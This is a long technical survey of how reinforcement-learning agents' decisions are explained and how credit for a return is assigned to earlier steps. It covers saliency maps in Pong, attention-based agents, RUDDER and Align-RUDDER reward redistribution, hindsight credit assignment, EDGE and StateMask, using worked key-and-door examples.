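In the best-known reading of a blur map, Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. When they watched it play, it seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim at the top. But as the ball approached and the agent positioned its paddle, the map highlighted almost only that paddle, and even the ball was dark. After the agent hit the shot, only the ball was bright.

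They concluded that the agent was probably exploiting the game's predictability. The ball and the opponent moved deterministically, so a precise series of actions could win the point with little need to watch either.

The map can't establish this, because the researchers blurred only the current frame. The agent's memory had already received a sharp view of the ball in every earlier frame, and a ball moving in a straight line is easy to extrapolate. Suppose the network estimates the ball's position by weighting a prediction from memory by 0.9 and the current frame by 0.1, and its action scores vary in proportion to the estimate. If the blur shifts the ball's apparent position by 4 pixels, the estimate moves by only 0.4 pixels. The same error repeated in every frame would eventually shift the estimate by the full 4 pixels. Because the saliency score squares the change in the action scores,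 the one-frame blur produces only a hundredth of the score that a sustained blur would, even though this network relies on the ball completely.

We would expect a dark ball in the saliency map both from an agent that plays a memorised sequence and from one that tracks the ball carefully. Blurring the ball throughout the rally would help to tell them apart. In Enduro, Shi and colleagues did far more damage by altering several recent frames than by altering one.

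The same group later studied the internals of similar agents in two papers. In one, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted a trained agent's memory and image features into discrete codes, then recorded which code followed which. This turns the agent into a finite-state machine, a set of memory states with one action each and rules for moving between them. For Pong, the simplified machine achieved a perfect score of 21 with only 3 states and 10 kinds of observation. Its next state depended only on the current observation, which suggests that the agent did not need memory.

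Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They studied a machine for a Pong agent with a kill shot before simplifying it in this way, and found a single point in each round at which the screen affected what came next. Using integrated gradients, with one screen as the baseline for another, they showed that the choice there depended mainly on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine followed a different loop of actions for each. They then deleted all the branches but one, which left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen and still scored 21. They could do the same, without losing points, in all seven deterministic Atari games they tried.

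The two results are compatible because a deterministic game can unfold the same way every time. When it does, the screen identifies the step and the step determines the screen, so the agent can pick its action from either. Koul and colleagues' transition table also contained only the combinations of screen and memory that occurred in recorded play, so it could not show what the agent would do if the two did not match.

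These findings support the suspicion that an agent could win at Pong without watching the ball. They don't show that the original agent did so, since the later agents had smaller memories and the fixed sequence came from editing the machine. They also show that a faithful saliency map can mislead. In Danesh and colleagues' unedited machine, the ball did affect the computation, so a map that highlighted it would have been faithful. But a viewer would naturally assume that the agent was using the ball to aim, when it was only using it to choose between equally good routines.

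*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives another example from Pong. The agents' importance maps looked sensible, but when the opponent was hidden, an agent could not reach the ball. The opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so agents can learn to position themselves using the paddle's location instead of the ball's.

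### Shrinking the memory by 1%

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the agent's memory, which their maps leave out. Memory has no spatial layout to blur, so they reduced the whole memory vector by 1% at each step and measured how much the policy changed. The effect peaked just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but the pattern was less clear in Space Invaders.

They called the results preliminary and noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, because that is when a small difference in position decides the point. A matching disturbance to the image features at the same steps would have been a useful comparison. If both effects peaked together, the peak would be weak evidence about memory in particular.

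The test can also miss memories that matter. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), in which each stored number c passes through tanh(c) on its way to the output, and tanh(c) levels off near 1 as c grows. If c = 3, shrinking it by 1% changes tanh(c) by about 0.0003, while erasing it would change tanh(c) by 0.995. The network's output could therefore depend completely on a fact stored as a large number and still barely change in the test. Even a large effect shows only when the network relies on its memory, not whether that memory holds the ball's path, the opponent's position or a count of steps.

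### Attention built into the network

Another approach is to design the network so that it produces a map as it plays. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this with an attention layer, which lets the part of the network that chooses actions receive only weighted summaries of the image. Their image-processing layers turn each screen into a 27 by 20 grid. Each cell (i,j) has a key k_ij, which describes what is there, and a value v_ij, which holds the information to pass on. At each step a recurrent controller sends out four queries. For each query q, the network computes

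A_ij = exp(q · k_ij) / Σ_{i′,j′} exp(q · k_{i′j′})

answer = Σ_{i,j} A_ij · v_ij

The weights A_ij add up to 1 and form the attention map when drawn over the screen. The controller receives only the four answers, its queries, the last action and the last reward, not the grid. If a cell's weight is 0, that cell contributes nothing to the answer at that step. A heatmap added afterwards to an ordinary network cannot guarantee this.

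With attention, the agent's median score across the Atari games was 407% of the human standard, compared with 285% for a network without it. When Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, scores in four games did not fall. They also applied the blur method to a Ms. Pac-Man frame. The resulting map for the policy matched one of the four attention maps, and the map for the value estimate matched another.

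But a high weight shows only that the network passed information on, not what later layers did with it. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.9 and a value of (5, 0), and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of (0, 5). The answer is their weighted sum, (4.5, 0.5). If the controller uses only the second number, its action depends entirely on the cell that looks faint. That cell would still pass the cut-off test, because 0.1 is slightly more than a tenth of 0.9.

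The layers before the attention also make the maps harder to interpret. They include a recurrent layer that can pass information from each cell to its neighbours at every step, so information from one end of the grid can reach the other within 26 steps. A bright cell may therefore hold information about another place and an earlier time. Danesh and colleagues criticise built-in attention on similar grounds, because the weights depend on the whole image and the memory, which the explanation leaves out. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not give a complete explanation.

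Even without recurrence, each cell in the grid depends on a patch of the screen rather than a single spot. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added attention to the standard Atari network, in which each unit of the last image layer receives a patch of 36 by 36 pixels from an 84 by 84 screen. Drawing the whole patch for each unit gives an accurate but very coarse map. Their redesigned network with smaller patches produced much sharper maps but usually played worse. In the shooting game BeamRider, for example, it averaged 866 points, against 6,949 for the standard network. Built-in attention also requires training a new agent, so it can't explain one that already exists.

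Chen and colleagues compared how well different methods could reconstruct an agent's actions. In Pac-Man, they identified the action each food pellet most supported, counted these as votes for pellets within a certain distance of the agent, and checked how often the winning action matched the agent's. Across their games, masking one feature at a time gave the best match in most cases, ahead of the gradient methods. In Pac-Man, the agreement was also higher than the best that earlier researchers had reported using attention weights. The comparison favours perturbation somewhat, because Chen and colleagues picked the voting distance that gave the highest agreement. It also tests prediction, so a high score doesn't show that the network computed its action in a similar way.

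## How reward redistribution divides a return among earlier steps

Each heatmap so far describes a single decision or prediction, so none can assign the 10 points that arrive at the door to the step at which the agent picked up the key. Reward redistribution does this for a whole episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed RUDDER, the best-known method, to speed up learning by giving an agent a delayed reward at the moment it earned it. One of them, Hochreiter, later proposed it as an explanation too. In his 2020 talk *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution*, he argued that people understand a strategy best when they can evaluate each action immediately, with no hidden consequences still to come.

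### From predictions to payments

RUDDER adds a second network, a recurrent LSTM, to the one that plays the game. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the LSTM on finished episodes so that after every step t it outputs g_t, a prediction of the return G of the whole episode.
2. Subtract each prediction from the next one: h_t = g_t − g_{t−1}. The prediction before the first step counts as 0.
3. Pay h_t to the agent as its reward for step t, in place of the original reward.
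4. After the last step T, pay a correction of G − g_T.

The differences add up to g_T, because every other prediction is added once and subtracted once. With the correction, the total is exactly G, however bad the predictions were. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread the correction evenly over all steps instead of adding it at the end.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which uses RUDDER for comparison, writes the training objective as

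(g_T − G)² + λ · (the average of (g_t − G)² over all steps)

The first term trains the network to predict the return accurately at the final step. The second term does the same at every earlier step, with a smaller weight λ, which encourages the network to change its prediction as soon as the evidence appears. Early predictions cannot always match the actual return because chance events are still to come. The squared error is smallest when g_t equals the average return of episodes that began the same way.

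An LSTM suits the task because the expected return often stays the same for long stretches. ml-jku's *Blog post to RUDDER*, from the Linz machine-learning institute where the method originated, describes the value of a state as a step function that jumps when the agent gets the key and again when it opens the door. A network without memory has to estimate the expected return again from every screen between those events, and each small error looks like a change. An LSTM can store the fact that the agent has the key and keep its output constant until something else happens.

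### What the theorems guarantee

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so every policy keeps the same expected return and the best policies remain the best. The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are, so it would also hold for a procedure that put the whole return on the first step or on a step chosen at random.

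A second theorem identifies the ideal division. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any step, the rewards still to come average zero. For a game that gives its only reward at the end, they proved that this happens exactly when the expected payment for step t is

Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where Q is the action value in the original game. It is easy to see why this works. After step t, the payments still to come add up to G − g_t. If g_t is the true average return from that point, the difference averages to zero. The blog post compares this to a ledger of expected reward that pays out whenever its balance changes, so that nothing remains owing.

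An optimal redistribution makes learning much simpler, because the agent can compare two actions in a state by averaging the redistributed rewards that immediately follow each one. These averages equal the action values in the original game minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages are unchanged.

### Credits in the key-and-door game

In the key-and-door game, an agent takes the key with probability p, and the key is worth 8 points on average. After the first step, a perfect predictor's prediction is 8p, since nothing has happened yet. The prediction rises to 8 if the agent takes the key or falls to 0 if the agent leaves it, and then does not change until the door. Taking the key therefore earns 8 − 8p = 8(1 − p), and leaving it earns −8p.

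For p = 0.5, the three possible episodes look like this:

| Episode | First step | Key step | Later steps | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, door pays | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Takes the key, door doesn't pay | 4 | 4 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The key step earns 4 whether or not the door pays, because the correction absorbs the randomness that makes raw returns so noisy.

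The first step also receives a reward of 4, although the agent's action there doesn't matter. This reward is the agent's average return at the start of the game. Every possible first action would have received it, so it has no effect on learning. But in a bar chart of the winning episode, the first step would look as important as taking the key.

The value of p matters more, because the reward assigned to taking the key equals its advantage, which shrinks as the agent takes the key more often. At p = 1, the return of a winning episode splits into 8, 0, 0 and a correction of 2, so the key step receives no reward. The win still depends on that step, since the expected return would fall from 8 to 0 if we replayed the episode and made the agent leave the key. But the prediction of 8 already accounted for the agent taking the key, so taking it did not change the prediction. Hochreiter's claim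 that an optimal redistribution "immediately credits actions for all they will cause" is therefore true only of the part of an action's effect that the prediction did not already include.

RUDDER's credit is therefore relative to a policy, much as an integrated gradient is relative to a baseline. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge this, and define both return decomposition and its optimal form for a particular policy. The gap between the two actions is still 8 at every value of p, so in theory the redistribution still shows what the key is worth. But an agent that always takes the key never produces an episode containing the −8, so the key's worth can't be seen in its recorded episodes. This is awkward for explanation, because an expert never breaks the habits it most depends on, so they receive zero redistributed reward.

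### Payments for luck

The ideal payment also contains something that isn't due to the agent's action. If no reward arrives before the end, we can split it in two:

[Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is the luck of landing in a state s_t that is better or worse than the agent could expect one step earlier.

The Choice, one of RUDDER's test problems, shows how large the second part can be. The agent's first action sends it into one of two regions, where it then moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states whatever it does. In the better region, each visit to a charged state adds to the final reward. If half the states it visits are charged and each visit adds 2 points, a perfect predictor's estimate rises by 1 at every charged state and falls by 1 at every neutral one. The redistributed reward is then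 nonzero at every step, although only the first action has any effect.

This helps learning because rewarding the lucky visits separately keeps their noise from obscuring the value of the first action. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER solved the problem in about 3,800 episodes on average, compared with about 22,900 for Monte Carlo learning and 171,600 for a temporal-difference method. Someone using the redistributed rewards as an explanation would need more information to tell which rewards reflect the agent's actions and which reflect luck.

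### What the predictor has to get right

The theory assumes finite episodes and no discounting. In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also had to split episodes into chunks of 512 steps to save computing time. The LSTM treated the start of each chunk as the start of an episode, and a value estimate replaced the rewards after the chunk ended. An action could therefore receive credit for a reward in a later chunk only through that estimate, and delayed rewards make such estimates unreliable.

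The theory also assumes an accurate predictor. If the predictions in a winning episode are 4, 8, 7 and 8, the redistributed rewards are 4, 4, −1 and 1. The total is right, but the last two steps receive a penalty and a bonus even though nothing happened on them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call these spurious rewards. They argue that an LSTM produces fewer of them than a network without memory because its successive predictions use the same stored information and tend to be wrong by similar amounts. Much of the error therefore cancels when each prediction is subtracted from the next.

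Calculating the true values instead takes a lot of computation. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimality condition to language models that write out their reasoning, and credits segments of the text for a correct final answer. Estimating the value at each segment by sampling many continuations would be too slow for training, or would require fewer, longer segments.

Redistribution can also fail when the final prediction is perfect. When the agent is at the door, its screen shows a key icon, and a network can correctly predict a return of 8 from that icon alone. If the network outputs 0 at every earlier step, the payments are 0, 0, 0 and then 8 at the door, so picking up the key gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", because the later state contains the effect of the earlier action and the network can predict the return without storing the action itself.

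This problem is common because theories of reinforcement learning normally require each state to contain everything that affects future rewards, so the state at the door has to record that the agent has the key. To avoid the problem, RUDDER feeds the LSTM the differences between successive steps. The icon changes only once, when the agent takes the key, so its difference is zero at all later steps. The network can then predict the return only by storing the event when it happens, which makes the prediction jump at that step.

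Formally, the assumption is that these differences are statistically independent, so later differences carry no information about earlier contributions. Real games can easily violate this assumption. If the door opens only for agents with the key, its opening reveals for a second time that the agent has the key. In the Atari experiments, the LSTM also received the current frame along with the difference between frames, so a key icon would have been visible at every step. Requiring accurate early predictions discourages explaining away but doesn't rule it out. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute RUDDER's poor results in the basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

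### Why subtract predictions?

Any contribution analysis method, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, could divide the predicted return among the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences between consecutive predictions because the other two methods use information from later in the episode to assign credit to an earlier step.

Integrated gradients can give the same action in the same state different rewards depending on what happens later. In a variant of the game, let k be 1 if the agent takes the key and d be 1 if it reaches the door in time, and let the final prediction be 8kd. With a baseline of zero, each event gets 4 when both happen. If the agent takes the key but runs out of time, the prediction is 0 and the key gets 0. The agent can still learn from the average, but this variation brings back some of the noise that redistribution was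 supposed to remove. A difference of predictions depends only on what has happened so far, so with a perfect predictor the reward for taking the key does not depend on later events.

When credit is calculated from differences in expected return, it depends on the order of events. Suppose a door needs two keys, and an agent takes each with probability one half. The expected return starts at 2, rises to 4 with the first key and to 8 with the second. The first key therefore gets a credit of 2 and the second gets 4, although the door needs both equally. Integrated gradients would give them 4 each. The second key's larger credit correctly measures how much the agent's prospects improved at that moment, but it does not mean that the second key was twice as important.

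### A task with a known answer

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also designed problems in which the rules determine the correct credit for each step. In Trace-Back, the agent makes 20 moves on a 15 by 15 grid. If it moves up and then right, it loses 50 points at the second step and gains 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other opening gains 50 points immediately and nothing later. From the third step on, the agent's moves are random regardless of what it chooses, so only its first two choices affect the return. The immediate reward is higher for the openings with the lower return.

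For an agent that opens at random among the four directions, moving up raises the expected return to 62.5, because the agent then has a one-in-four chance of going on to 100. A perfect redistribution would therefore assign 62.5 and 37.5 to the two moves of the successful opening, and zero to each later step. If the agent moves up and then in a wrong direction, it would assign 62.5 and −12.5 to those moves.

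With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed roughly 1,000 to 1,200 episodes, depending on the variant, to reach 90% of the maximum return, while a standard temporal-difference method needed about 187,000. The best of the reward-shaping methods, which add rewards to the original ones instead of replacing them, needed about 36,000, even though Arjona-Medina and colleagues built the added rewards from RUDDER's redistribution. Lengthening the delay from 6 steps to 25 barely slowed RUDDER.

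This comparison excludes Monte Carlo learning on the grounds that it solves the task very quickly. The result therefore applies only to methods that pass reward information backwards, and the evidence for RUDDER's advantage over Monte Carlo learning comes from noisier problems such as The Choice. The experiment measured learning time and the estimated values of the moves at the second step. The second measure partly checks the credit, since a correct estimate has to favor moving right despite the immediate loss. A full check would compare the redistributed rewards for all 20 steps with the known answer.

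### Fifty-two Atari games

The Atari experiments compared an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with the same agent plus RUDDER. Each version played 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. On average, RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23.

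These margins are slim. If each game were a coin toss between two equally good versions, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight. The evidence is better in the four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, 820 to 1,350 in Venture and 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. RUDDER did badly in some other games, including Gopher, where the score fell from 102,916 to 23,367, and Hero, where it fell from 32,383 to 15,068 and the researchers observed spurious rewards. They had warned that the method might not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

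Arjona-Medina and colleagues also looked at which steps received the redistributed reward. In Bowling, the score comes only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER rewarded the agent for steering the ball toward the pins. In Venture, it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for getting closer to the treasure. They describe this as visual confirmation that the redistribution is meaningful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it confirms that the credit is plausible, because the people judging it already knew how to play.

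### Faster learning and correct credit

Fast learning does not show that the credit was right, because an agent can learn the right behaviour from rewards of almost any size, as long as they rank the actions correctly. If leaving the key gets a smaller reward than taking it, the agent will learn to take it whether the key step gets 1, 4 or 40 points. An error that is the same for every action in a state, such as the 4 points for the meaningless first step, does not change which action the agent learns to prefer.

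The blog post on RUDDER reports that when the agent had already solved The Choice, the LSTM's predictions early in the episode were still poor because the returns varied so much. The agent had therefore learned the right first action from a redistribution based on predictions that were far from ideal.

The Atari system also did not test how the credit was divided. It mixed the original and redistributed rewards, giving the redistributed rewards more weight when the LSTM's final prediction was closer to the actual return, and no weight if the error exceeded a fifth of its maximum. This checks only the predicted total, so an accurate predictor that put the whole reward on the last step would pass.

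Uniform redistribution assumes that every step contributed equally to the return, which is false in almost any game. It gives each combination of state and action the average return of the episodes that contained it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, nevertheless credit it with the best earlier results on tasks that give only one score per episode.

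### One reward function for every step

Ren and colleagues' own method assumes that the return is approximately a sum of hidden rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action:

G ≈ r̂(s_0, a_0) + r̂(s_1, a_1) + … + r̂(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})

Here T is the number of steps. They train a network r̂ to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Unlike RUDDER's LSTM, the network needs no memory of the episode. Treating the return as a sum over steps is natural for tasks such as running as far as possible, where the total distance is the sum of the distances covered at each step, and their experiments used simulated robots on tasks of this general kind. They report substantial improvements over earlier methods.

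The assumption also fails when a door needs two keys and the state doesn't record what the agent is carrying. The sum would have to be 0 with one key or none and 8 with both, which is impossible if each key has a fixed reward. An LSTM could remember that the agent picked up both keys.

When the state does record the key, too many ways of dividing the return fit the data. In the ordinary key-and-door game, r̂ could give 8 points for taking the key, 8 for standing at the door with it, or a small amount for every step spent carrying it, and all three predict the average return equally well. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there is only one score per episode to learn from and a great many steps to divide it among.

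The method's choice among the possible ways to divide the return comes from a shortcut. Adding up r̂ over a long episode is slow, so the method adds up r̂ for K randomly chosen steps and multiplies by T/K. Training on these samples provably amounts to training on the full sum plus a penalty on how much r̂ varies within an episode. The penalty disappears when K = T and is largest when K = 1, where the method becomes uniform redistribution.

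With ten irrelevant steps between the key and the door, the game lasts 13 steps. If the agent takes the key half the time, uniform redistribution with K = 1 gives 8/13 (about 0.62) to the step that takes the key and to every later step spent carrying it. The first step gets 0.31, and later steps without the key get 0. The agent can learn from these rewards to take the key, but a chart of them would also show it earning the same reward for each step along a corridor. If the agent always takes the key (p = 1), uniform redistribution gives 0.62 to every step, including the first, while RUDDER would give the key step nothing. Neither chart would show that the win depended on the key.

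*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) resolves the ambiguity with outside information. It builds a graph of explanations for what happened in an episode and places the reward at the events named in the graph. The credit is only as accurate as the graph, and using the redistribution as evidence for the explanation would be circular.

### Judging an action by its outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much it reveals about the earlier action. Let h(a | s, outcome) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given what happened later. By Bayes' rule,

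h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of that outcome, and a ratio above 1 means it made the outcome more likely. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes the ratio as a measure of the action's relevance. The ratio contains no term that shrinks with time, so an early action can receive as much credit as a recent one.

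One version of the method uses the return as the outcome and gives the action this much credit:

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)) · G

In the key-and-door game with p = 0.5, the agent wins only if it takes the key, so h = 1 and taking the key gets a credit of (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 in a winning episode. The credit is 0 when the door gives no reward, so the average is 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as the credit RUDDER assigns. For other values of p, the average is again 8(1 − p), so this credit is also zero once the agent always takes the key.

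The formula gives the wrong credit for leaving the key. The return after this action is always 0, so the credit is always 0, although the true advantage is −4. Harutyunyan and colleagues state that every return the policy can produce must have some chance of following the action in question. This condition fails here because a return of 10 can't follow leaving the key.

Their other version uses a later state as the outcome, and estimates

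Q(s, a) = (the immediate reward) + the average of Σ_k [h(a | s, s_k) / π(a | s)] · r_k

where r_k is the reward received in the later state s_k, without discounting. Given a state in which the agent stands at the door with the key, h is 1 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. The formula then gives the correct values of 8 and 0. It also learns about both actions from one episode: when the agent takes the key and wins, the 10 points count double for taking it and count for nothing toward leaving it. RUDDER pays only for the actions that the agent actually took.

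This version depends on the later state showing what the agent did earlier. If the screen at the door has no key icon, it looks the same whether or not the agent picked up the key, so h equals π and the key appears irrelevant. The state-based hindsight method therefore requires evidence of the key to be visible when the reward arrives, whereas RUDDER requires that evidence to appear once and not be repeated.

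Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small problems, averaging 100 runs on each. When they hid the identity of the later state, only the return-based version kept its advantage. When they added random rewards along the way, like the apples in Key-to-Door, the state-based version was the most robust. The return-based version did about as well as the ordinary baseline, because it had to learn how the random rewards affected the total.

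*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open question. The credit is the hindsight probability of an action, h, divided by the policy's probability of taking it, so a small error in h becomes a large error in the credit when the policy rarely takes the action.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates h with the agent's own language model instead of training a separate network. The method adds the outcome to the model's prompt and uses the model to estimate how probable the earlier action was, relying on its general knowledge of which actions lead to which results. The estimate is therefore based on what usually matters rather than on the agent's own episodes. A model trained on stories about keys and doors might rate the key highly even in a game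 whose door was never locked.

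## Whether credited steps explain the agent's decisions

An agent can learn well from credit that would mislead a human reader, so RUDDER's success in training is weak evidence of its value as an explanation. Dinu and Hofmarcher argue that redistribution also explains agents. They identify the steps with the largest shares of the predicted return as the key events, which in order make up the strategy.

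They concede that RUDDER is awkward for this purpose. An LSTM has trouble learning sharp jumps, so its predictions often change only slightly from one event to the next. Someone would have to inspect many episodes to spot the common sub-tasks. They recommend a variant, Align-RUDDER, which replaces the LSTM with a technique biologists use to compare proteins.

### Aligning expert episodes

Related proteins in different species share certain stretches of their sequences, and biologists find these stretches by lining the sequences up. Align-RUDDER does the same with a few successful episodes, called demonstrations:

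1. Group the changes between consecutive states into about 20 kinds of event, and write each demonstration as a sequence of events. The actions drop out at this point.
2. Score each possible pairing of events. Pairing an event of kind i with another of the same kind scores 1/p_i, where p_i is that kind's share of all events in the demonstrations, so rare events count for more. Pairing two different kinds scores a constant, usually slightly below zero.
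3. Line up the demonstrations, with gaps where necessary, to make the total score as high as possible.
4. Build a profile from the frequency of each event at each position in the alignment.
5. Compare a new episode with the profile after every step. If S_t is the alignment score up to step t, the reward for that step is proportional to S_t − S_{t−1}.

As in RUDDER, a correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the actual return.

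Align-RUDDER has one clear advantage over RUDDER in the key-and-door game. If every expert takes the key, RUDDER's ideal redistribution gives that step no credit, while Align-RUDDER gives it a large reward because it appears in every demonstration. But if every expert also jumped unnecessarily once in front of the door, and the jump registered as an event, Align-RUDDER would reward it as much as taking the key, because it would be just as rare and as widely shared. The method aligns only these successes, so it has no episodes in which a player won without jumping.

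Dinu and Hofmarcher report two applications. In grid worlds with four and eight rooms, the redistributed reward went to entering a portal, getting from one door to the next and reaching the goal. They also aligned the ten human episodes that obtained a diamond fastest in Minecraft, where players must gather materials and craft tools before they can mine one. The 19 kinds of event were gains of particular items, and the profile resembled a recipe that begins with logs and planks and ends with an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Agents trained on the 31 sub-tasks from this profile obtained a diamond in 0.1% of cases, which corresponds to about 80% success on each sub-task if all are equally hard.

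The paper also acknowledges several limits. With many more than 20 kinds of event, a good alignment is indistinguishable from a chance one, but merging kinds to reduce the number may hide the events that matter. If the experts followed different strategies, there may be no common pattern to align, and the whole reward then stays at the end of the episode. The paper suggests using at least two demonstrations of each strategy. The profile also inherits any bias in the experts' decisions.

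### Network, strategy or task

The Minecraft profile can't explain a network's decisions, because it comes from human demonstrations. Dinu and Hofmarcher point out that the same procedure works on any agent's episodes, and the profile would then show what that agent's successes have in common. This would be a useful description of behaviour, but it couldn't show what on the screen prompted any action, because Align-RUDDER discards the actions and doesn't examine the network.

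The game's rules also determine much of the recipe. Nobody can craft an iron pickaxe without iron, so these events appear in roughly the same order whoever is playing and don't reveal a strategy. Dinu and Hofmarcher were surprised that most of the experts made no torches, although they were digging in near-darkness. That choice reveals more about the players because the rules left it open. An agent's behavior is most informative where it could have acted differently and still succeeded.

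When researchers train an agent with Align-RUDDER, they reward it for following the alignment, so the alignment describes what they wanted the agent to do. Dinu and Hofmarcher write that the alignment also explains the agent's behaviour. They compare how often the trained agent and the human players obtained each item, which shows how far the agent gets through the recipe but not why it fails where it does.

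### Steps that predict the result

Other researchers start with a trained agent and look for the steps that decided its episodes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, fit a second model to a record of the agent's episodes and their results, without access to the agent's network or value estimates. A recurrent network summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each summary into a number f_t, taking account of similarities both between steps and between whole episodes. The predicted result is a weighted sum:

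y ≈ w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_T f_T

EDGE treats the steps with the largest weights as the most important. In its main version, each weight belongs to a step number, so step 40 has the same weight in every episode. This suits games that unfold in much the same way each time. If an agent finds a key at step 3 in one episode and at step 9 in another, no single weight can mark that event. EDGE can partly make up for this by also selecting steps that correlate strongly with the top-weighted ones.

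A large weight shows only that a step helps predict the result. In a Pong episode that the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict defeat, but the mistake may have come earlier.

Guo and colleagues therefore tested the chosen steps by changing the agent's actions. They took the K most important steps, found the longest unbroken run among them, and replayed the episode up to that point. The agent then acted at random until the end of the run, after which its own policy finished the game. If the run covers a share p_l of the episode and the result changes by a share p_d of the largest possible change, the score is

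log(p_l) − log(p_d)

and lower is better. Ten steps out of 100 that completely reverse the result score log(0.1) − log(1) = −2.3, and so do five steps that change it by half. EDGE had the best scores in all three games, which were Pong and two contests between simulated robots.

In a second test, they identified the 30 most important step numbers across 2,000 games that the agent had won, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with EDGE's steps and by 20 with RUDDER's. In the robot game You-Shall-Not-Pass, it fell by 35 and 33 points, a difference well within the variation between runs. The main comparison doesn't include 30 steps picked at random, which would have shown how much random actions lower the win rate when the steps aren't chosen for their importance.

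Another experiment tests the agent's reasons more directly. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and an adversarial blocker can make the runner fail by deliberately falling over. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at the steps EDGE had marked as critical in games the runner lost. The runner's win rate rose by 35 points, compared with 9 points when they used the steps RUDDER marked. Because they changed the network's input rather than the agent's actions, the result is evidence that seeing the blocker caused the runner's bad moves.

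### Randomising the steps that don't matter

EDGE depends on predicting the result, which gets harder as episodes get longer. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, avoid prediction by training a second network, the mask, which determines at each step whether the agent acts as usual or at random. Training pushes the mask to randomise as many steps as possible while minimising

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

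where η is the expected return. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves it alone. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5% on average and by 15% at worst.

In the key-and-door game, an agent that always takes the key would lose 8 points of expected return if the mask replaced that action with "leave", and none if the mask randomised its action at any other step. StateMask should therefore single out the step where the agent takes the key, but RUDDER's redistribution gives that step no reward.

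Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two methods based on value estimates. One picks the steps with the highest estimated value, V(s), and the other, LazyMDP, picks those where the best action's value most exceeds the average over the agent's actions. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate changed when it acted at random in the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. DouDizhu is a Chinese card game.

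| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Connect 4 | DouDizhu | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −63 | −3 | −33 | 0 | −70 |
| Highest V(s) | 0 | −15 | −26 | −19 | −77 |
| LazyMDP | −36 | −29 | −23 | −25 | −72 |
| StateMask | −85 | −36 | −35 | −30 | −83 |

StateMask did the most damage in every game, although its lead in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is small relative to the variation between runs. The zero for the highest V(s) in Pong shows why a value estimate is a poor guide to important decisions. V(s) is high when the agent is doing well, and its next action may not matter then. EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass is far from the 35-point fall reported for the same game in the EDGE paper. That test attacked 30 fixed steps instead of a tenth of the episode, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that these scores depend heavily on the set-up.

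Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos with the important steps highlighted and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of these people, 71% chose StateMask's explanation for a near-optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one. Their answers measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the agent's decisions.

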